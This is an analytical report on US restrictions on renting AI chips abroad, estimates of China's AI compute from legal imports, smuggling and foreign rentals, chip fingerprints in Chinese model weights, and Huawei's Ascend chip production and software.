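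BIS's 2025 guidance also fits badly with its current reading of the rules. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the agency warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, which obliges the supplier to look further. If renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company already needed a licence, whatever the purpose, it is odd that BIS didn't tell the industry so directly.

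There is also a dispute over whether BIS can regulate renting at all. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it to control exports, reexports and transfers of items. WilmerHale notes that BIS had advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law.

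BIS's strongest legal argument is that the new rule attaches the licence to hardware. Shipping chips to a foreign data centre is a physical export, and export controls have long depended on what the recipient intends to do with the goods. The argument is much weaker for chips that are already installed and do not move, because BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a "transfer" of chips that the customer never possesses. The 90-day requirement for existing operators is the part most vulnerable to a legal challenge since, as WilmerHale observes, BIS does not specify which prohibition those licences would lift. A court could accept the control on new shipments but reject its application to services from existing chips. Even then, an operator that needs more American chips every year would have a strong reason to comply.

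### The response since mid-November

China has threatened to retaliate but has not yet announced specific measures. On 17 November the foreign ministry accused the United States of economic coercion and promised "necessary" steps (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, and asked to settle the dispute through consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

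Two days later, on the day the rule took effect, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and were conspicuously friendly. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and China's account of the meeting did not include them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The H200 policy, under which China may buy chips a generation behind the best, follows much the same reasoning.

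China has considerable means of retaliation. It had suspended a ban on exporting antimony, and gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised semiconductors, to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The two presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

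Some members of the president's party support the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, so a new Congress will decide whether to give BIS the explicit authority over remote access that the Remote Access Security Act would have provided.

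## How much computing power do Chinese developers still get?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they count different chips. Chinese developers can import chips under licence, buy Chinese-made or smuggled ones, or rent time on chips in other countries. Company accounts cover the legal imports fairly well, but nobody has reliable records of the smuggling or the renting, and renting may be the largest source.

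### Why the totals differ

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought, but not smuggled chips. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because it tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them.

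Epoch AI has also used customs records and production figures to work out where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent to the United States. A chip in a Malaysian data centre counts towards Malaysia's share, even if a Chinese company is its only user.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, added rented chips to the count. His *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. He compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million for the world.

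| Source of compute, from ChinaTalk's figures | H100-equivalents | Running total as a share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese-made chips | 200,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 14.2% |

The running total comes close to both of Epoch AI's figures. Legal imports and Huawei chips, the two categories in the ownership estimate, come to 5.8 per cent. All chips physically in China come to 9.1 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent in the customs data. ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI, and the customs data cover a different period, so the agreement is limited evidence, but it suggests that the published totals don't really contradict each other. The widest total is the most relevant to what Chinese developers can do, but more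 than half of it is smuggled and rented chips, the two least certain items.

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated the total from the work that China's chips do. He estimated that serving every kind of request, from chatbots to video surveillance, keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so he divided by 55 per cent to get 431,000 installed chips, then added 128,000 for training. He assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which brought his total to 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's figure.

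This is weak support because the result depends heavily on the last assumption. The total is 5.6 million if 10 per cent of the chips are in use, and 1.9 million if 30 per cent are. Corvino also seems to count idle time twice, since his 431,000 installed chips already include idle ones. Dividing only the chips in use by 20 per cent would give about 1.4 million.

A Chinese government speech that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk may be a better check. According to the speech, China had 1.59 million petaFLOP a second of AI compute at the end of 2025, where a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion FLOP. If that means 16-bit speed without sparsity, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. A different bit length would change the comparison considerably.

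### Licensed imports and Beijing's limits

Nearly half of the 460,000 H100-equivalents that China imported legally are H20s. ChinaTalk estimates that China imported about 1.5 million of these chips. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic so slowly, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.8 million H100s. China's legal imports are therefore much more useful for running models than their place in the table suggests. Most of the other legal imports are H800s, A100s and A800s, which Chinese companies bought before the rules of 2022 and 2023 stopped the sales.

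Since the summer of 2025, Beijing has limited these imports as much as Washington has. After the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Chinese government told companies to stop buying the chips, citing security concerns. That left about 700,000 without buyers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. The same thing then happened with the faster H200. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to start with 40,000 to 80,000 chips, but that Beijing had not approved any purchases.

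By July 2026 Beijing had settled on a narrower policy. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 across all companies, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. The technology publication The Information first reported this, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The policy reserves American chips for training, which is harder to do without them. Epoch AI concludes from a study of job advertisements that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but probably rarely use them for the main training of large models.

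Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. It did not say how many chips it sold, but at $25,000 each, roughly the H100 price implied by Epoch AI's smuggling data, the total would be just under 100,000. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

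Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count. The number is less certain than Nvidia's sales figures because the sources are anonymous and Nvidia did not comment. At $25,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the quarter's reported sales. It is unclear who owns the chips.

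Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and expects no revenue from them, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She did not give a reason. The halt came a day after the US government announced its new restrictions on renting chips abroad. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The chips in Hong Kong could still enter the mainland if Beijing changed its mind.

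Supply from all the routes together appears to fall well short of demand, judging by prices in China's unofficial market. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a slower Nvidia product that the export rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Kress's announcement covered only licensed Hopper products, so these cards may now be the main legal source of Nvidia chips.

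### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the volume of smuggling in two ways. It counts the chips that go missing from legitimate supply chains, and it counts those on sale in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and somebody in China has to buy it.

Epoch AI added up the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips were diverted. The total is about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of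 the allegations, and in the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers reached China.

Epoch AI reduced these figures to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China. It then scaled them up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. It estimated a total of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

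Epoch AI estimated sales inside China by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, so it allowed for 38 to 150 in 2024. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate, and it used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips. After accounting for buyers who don't use a dealer, it estimated total sales at 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

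Epoch AI then averaged the two results, giving more weight to the diversion cases, and estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the central estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute. The combined range is narrower than either original range because averaging cancels some of the error, but only to the extent that the errors are independent. Both methods rely on what journalists and investigators found, so a large undiscovered operation would make both results too low, and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

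Other estimates are similar, but they rely on some of the same data and methods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk used that estimate to calculate its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for counting dealers' sales. A single case can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of the Supermicro case.

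In the press article *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, Mahadik says Epoch AI estimated that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimate in its own report is about 466,000 chips, and the top of its range is 1.09 million. Mahadik also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. He says that could mean up to 1.5 million chips, which is also above Epoch AI's range.

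Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. But two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons. When goods pass through a third port, for instance, one country may record where they were made and the other where they went next.

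C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips. Its total was almost certainly too low, it concluded, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. But smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legal ones. Nvidia doesn't service them, and ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear how well they work in large clusters, where faults are common and one failed chip can hold up many others.

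### Renting abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad before the November 2026 rule, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the best available figure. Zakaria assigned a plausible range to each known project, then added an allowance for unreported ones. The most important known project is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He also included Alibaba's and Tencent's projects in South-East Asia, and data centres in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. He asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would say.

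Some individual projects are large enough to make the total plausible. A Wall Street Journal report that Mahadik cites described 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. ChinaTalk counts a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so this project alone would equal about 90,000 H100s. Mahadik also cites an Epoch AI figure of over 275,000 Nvidia chips imported into Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. If that figure is right, and every chip was a Blackwell used by Chinese customers, they would equal about 690,000 H100s. That is still below ChinaTalk's central estimate, so Chinese developers would probably have to rent a good deal of computing power in other countries too for the estimate to be right.

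ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with a distant data centre. The delay probably matters less than ChinaTalk suggests, because during training the chips constantly exchange data with each other in the same place and rarely need to contact the developer. Developers can also send the training text in advance. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with data on hard drives, planning to train models there and take them home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. Legal restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a greater obstacle than distance.

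Renting also gives Chinese developers newer chips than they can legally import. The H20s and H200s that the United States has allowed into China belong to the Hopper generation, while many of the data centres in South-East Asia have Blackwell chips. The November rule is aimed at these rentals, which Nvidia had already begun to restrict. Earlier that month, the company reportedly asked its data-centre partners to earn at least 51 per cent of their cloud revenue from customers outside China, according to Sen's *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. A large data centre could have met that request and still rented tens of thousands of chips to Chinese developers, which the new rule would allow only with a licence.

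### Chip fingerprints in published models

American officials have accused particular Chinese developers of using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2026 that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi series of open-weight models, had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, possibly to train its models. US rules prohibited selling GB300s to Moonshot, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that renting them in Thailand was apparently legal at the time. Officials had not published technical evidence for such claims.

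On 12 November, Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported that the published weights of some Chinese models contain traces of the chips that created them. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking starting values, which a formula calculates from a number called the seed. Anyone who uses the same software, seed and type of chip will get identical values.

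The type of chip matters because a chip divides the work among parallel workers, called threads. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97 in the list of weights. With 40 threads, it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. The spacing therefore shows how many threads were used.

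The number of threads a chip uses to fill a large set of weights depends on how many processing cores it has. Hopper chips have 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Each core runs 2,048 threads for this task, so an H100 divides the work among about 270,000 threads, a B200 among about 303,000 and a GB200 among about 311,000.

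Training changes most of a model's starting weights, but not necessarily all of them. A model's vocabulary usually includes some tokens that never appear in the training text, so their weights can keep their original values. Other weights change but still bear a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to find those that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested each match on weights he had kept out of the search. With so many attempts, some will match by luck, but he calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest results for the six Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

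DePue also ran the software on real chips. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, but a B300 could not. For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly, and the H100 reproduced none. Of the other 24 rows, 16 matched closely and training had partly altered 8, according to the Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested. His group also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer for all of them.

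Six Chinese models released since April 2026 have fingerprints that match Blackwell chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the B200 or B300, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash match the GB200 or GB300. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper chips, as do the latest models the group examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. A Hopper match doesn't show that a developer followed US rules, because the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, leaves the same fingerprint as the H100, which Nvidia could not sell there.

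An AMD chip could in principle produce the same pattern. DePue limited an MI300X to 148 or 152 of its 304 cores and got the same layout as a Blackwell chip. Other numerical details ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and he considers it very unlikely for the other five models, since a developer would have little reason to switch off half of an expensive chip. Even if a developer did use the MI300X, the United States restricts exports of that chip to China too.

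The evidence that these developers had access to Blackwell chips is therefore strong, at least for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which DePue tested on real hardware. It is less certain that they trained the models on them. Creating the starting values takes very little time, so a developer could do it on one chip and train the model on others. That would be odd for a large model, but the weights don't rule it out. They also don't show where the chips were, so the findings for Kimi K3 fit both of Kratsios's allegations equally well. Unemployment Labs says it has not established whether anyone broke export controls, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The companies had not commented in the reports that The Vanguard reviewed.

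Few outsiders have checked the work. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, an article in Vietnamese, cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code covered only five sets of weights and omitted DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The published weights and code should make at least some of the tests fairly easy to repeat.

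The group's estimates of how many chips the developers used are much less reliable than its identification of the chips. The group has revised these estimates and says it is not confident in them, because they depend on guesses about how much text was used for training, how long the run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked. One published set of estimates gives 4,500 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five largest runs combined.

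Even if the true numbers are several times higher, they are still small compared with China's total compute. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 12,000 Blackwell chips come to about 30,000, or roughly 1 per cent of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million. Kimi K3's share of 4,500 GB300s would be about 11,000, close to the cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example. A country can be very short of chips overall and still have enough for several large training runs. The new limit on renting could make such runs harder to do abroad, since 4,500 GB300s would be about twenty times what a data centre can offer Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence.

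The shortage of computing power is easier to see once a model has users. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot ran out of capacity to serve Kimi K3 soon after releasing it and put new subscribers on a waiting list. Because the weights were public, companies with more chips could offer the model instead.

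## Can Chinese-made chips replace the restricted ones?

Huawei's Ascend chips already run popular AI models in China, but each one is much slower than Nvidia's best and Huawei can't make nearly enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. Cambricon, Moore Threads and others also make AI chips in China, but Huawei is the largest producer, and most of the evidence concerns Ascend.

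### How the Ascend chips compare

Huawei designed the current Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, is meant for prefill, the stage when a model processes the prompt. The 950DT has faster memory, which suits training and generating text, and Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026. The table combines figures from Epoch AI and *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

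| | Ascend 910C (2024) | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 752 | – | – | 989 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit speed | no native support | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| 4-bit speed | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | no native support | 13,500 |
| Memory, GB | 128 | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB a second | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 |
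| Links to other chips, GB a second each way | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 900 |
| Rated power, watts | 700 | – | – | 700 | 1,200 |

In 8-bit calculations, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the four-year-old H100. It is also slower than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. On total processing performance, the measure used in US export controls, the 950 scores 8,000, the 910C about 12,000 and the H100 about 15,800. The 950DT version has more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it should do well at generating text.

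Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. That is generous, since the 950PR has half the H100's memory bandwidth. It matches the H100's arithmetic speed only when it uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit ones. Developers can often run trained models at 4 bits, but they usually train them with more bits.

Nvidia's current B300 is about 4.5 times as fast as the 950 at 8-bit arithmetic and nearly 7 times as fast at 4-bit. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000 and a 950DT about $20,000. At those prices, the two would have the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 would still do 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

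Going by its specifications, the 910C should reach 76 per cent of the H100's speed, but it reached only about 60 per cent in DeepSeek's tests, according to Blablová and Rahman. At its rated power, it also does only about half as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the B300.

### Where production gets stuck

An AI chip needs a processor die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that joins them. Huawei designs the processor, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, now manufactures it. Export controls bar China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. SMIC therefore prints fine features by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process Taiwan's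 TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Defects matter more on large dies. If they fall at random, the share of dies without one, called the yield, is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimetres would have a yield of 18 per cent, and the 950's dies of about 400 would have 35 per cent. A wafer also has room for more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get over three times as many working ones from it. This is probably why Huawei accepted a slower chip.

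Yields mattered less to Huawei while it had dies from TSMC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them in breach of the export controls. Each 910C uses two dies. The analysis forecast that the stock would run out by mid-2026, but that SMIC would have enough capacity by then to replace it. But Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

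HBM is a tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales, and Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share in 2026.

The 950PR uses a less scarce type of memory. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the chip uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, because the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design. Either way, its low bandwidth matters less for prefill than for generating text. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, half of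 them 950PRs.

China's HBM industry is only starting. No Chinese company could make HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, has sent samples of an advanced type, HBM3E, to several chip designers. Its yields are only about 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK hynix, and in tests the samples performed more like the previous type. CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in nine months, so it has plenty of money to improve its HBM. But its main business earns a gross margin of about 85 per cent, so it may have little commercial reason to move wafers to HBM quickly.

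### What the 4 per cent and 1 per cent rest on

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. It uses the chips' rated speed to convert these figures to H100-equivalents, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is therefore 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei.

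| Huawei's estimated production in 2026 | Chips | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese-made memory other than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

The figures for smuggled memory are speculative. Epoch AI derived them partly from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors accused of smuggling. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also looks optimistic, since CXMT is not yet producing HBM in volume and nobody has confirmed that XMC, the other supplier Epoch AI counts, is producing any. But excluding those chips would lower Huawei's total by only about a seventh.

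The forecast of about 1 per cent by 2028 covers the narrower case in which Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that finished chips appear five months after the wafers enter production. This gives Huawei about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

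Epoch AI splits the gap into how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more compute it pairs with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory production would catch up considerably, but Nvidia's faster chips would cancel most of the gain. Huawei would compare better if output were measured by memory bandwidth, reaching about 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

The 1 per cent figure excludes chips such as the 950PR, although their memory can also come from Chinese factories. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of these chips in 2026, which alone would equal about 1.6 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. So 1 per cent is closer to a lower bound than a prediction. Smuggling could raise the figure, but probably not by enough to matter much. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could give it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, the figure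 would still be only about 11 per cent.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. Nvidia uses copper cables inside the rack, but copper can't carry fast signals far enough to connect the CloudMatrix's 16 racks. Huawei connects them with optical links, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Any chip can still exchange data with any other at 400 GB a second in each direction.

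The system performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly twice as many as 72 Nvidia B200s. Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, so each operation takes roughly twice the electricity. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) estimates two to four times the electricity for the same output. China can supply the electricity, but operators still have to pay for it and for the extra cooling.

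More parts also mean more failures. CloudMatrix contains 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. If 1 per cent of them failed each year, a single system would have more than one failure a week. During training, a single fault can hold up hundreds of other chips.

The arrangement works best for serving mixture-of-experts models. Huawei can put one expert, or sub-network, on each die, so each chip stores and runs only a small part of the model. Training and other work that moves large amounts of data between distant chips will gain less from it.

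Distance between chips is a greater problem in larger systems. The design for Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips, in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024. Each chip can send 1 TB a second into the network, but traffic between distant groups shares connections that may become congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to tell how much this slows the system. Huawei may also have scaled back its plans. Epoch AI lists the next version, the Atlas 960, at 15,488 chips, but Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reports that the system Huawei presented in September holds up to 4,096, compared with 1,024 before. The two sources may be counting different things, since 1,024 is the size of one group in the older design.

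Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 910Cs in total.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for computing and cost $6.4 billion. The estimates are based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. The site's capacity grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. It should then grow more slowly, reaching an estimated 141,000 by early 2028.

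Epoch AI also found that Horinger has just 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Still, if Horinger's chips worked together as efficiently as H100s usually do, in about six months they could perform as much computation as Grok 4's training run required. How efficiently they can work together depends largely on software.

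### The software problem

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit that relies on another layer of software to divide each calculation among each chip's cores, move data into place and coordinate the chips. On Nvidia's chips that layer is CUDA, which developers have been using and improving since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than ten years younger. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN poorly documented and prone to crashes, and that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training programs onto it.

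Software can matter as much as the choice of chip. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. A weakness of that size in CANN, Huawei's chip software, would slow Huawei's chips by about the same factor as the gap in 8-bit speed between its 950 and Nvidia's B300.

The software is improving. Huawei began opening CANN's code to outside developers in 2025, so they can now fix faults themselves. An add-on lets ordinary PyTorch programs run on Ascend, and the 950 also supports CUDA's style of programming. As more Chinese companies use the chips, they will find more faults. Bruegel considers it uncertain whether Huawei will close the gap.

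### Running models and training them

Serving a finished model is easier than training one. Engineers can adapt a model to the chip once and then run it millions of times, and a fault usually interrupts only a few users. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues found that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western chips. DeepSeek worked with Huawei before releasing its V4 model in April 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, now serves its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now serve popular models and are beginning to power training runs.

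The weights of DeepSeek-V4, however, show distinctive signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the model that did most to increase demand for Huawei's Ascend chips was probably trained on American hardware. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend with help from Huawei engineers, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

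Some developers say they have trained models entirely on Chinese chips. The earliest known case is iFlytek's Spark 3.5, a language model from January 2024. A year later, iFlytek followed it with a reasoning model, Spark X1. Huawei has also trained its own models on its Ascend chips, but the training runs it has disclosed used only several thousand chips.

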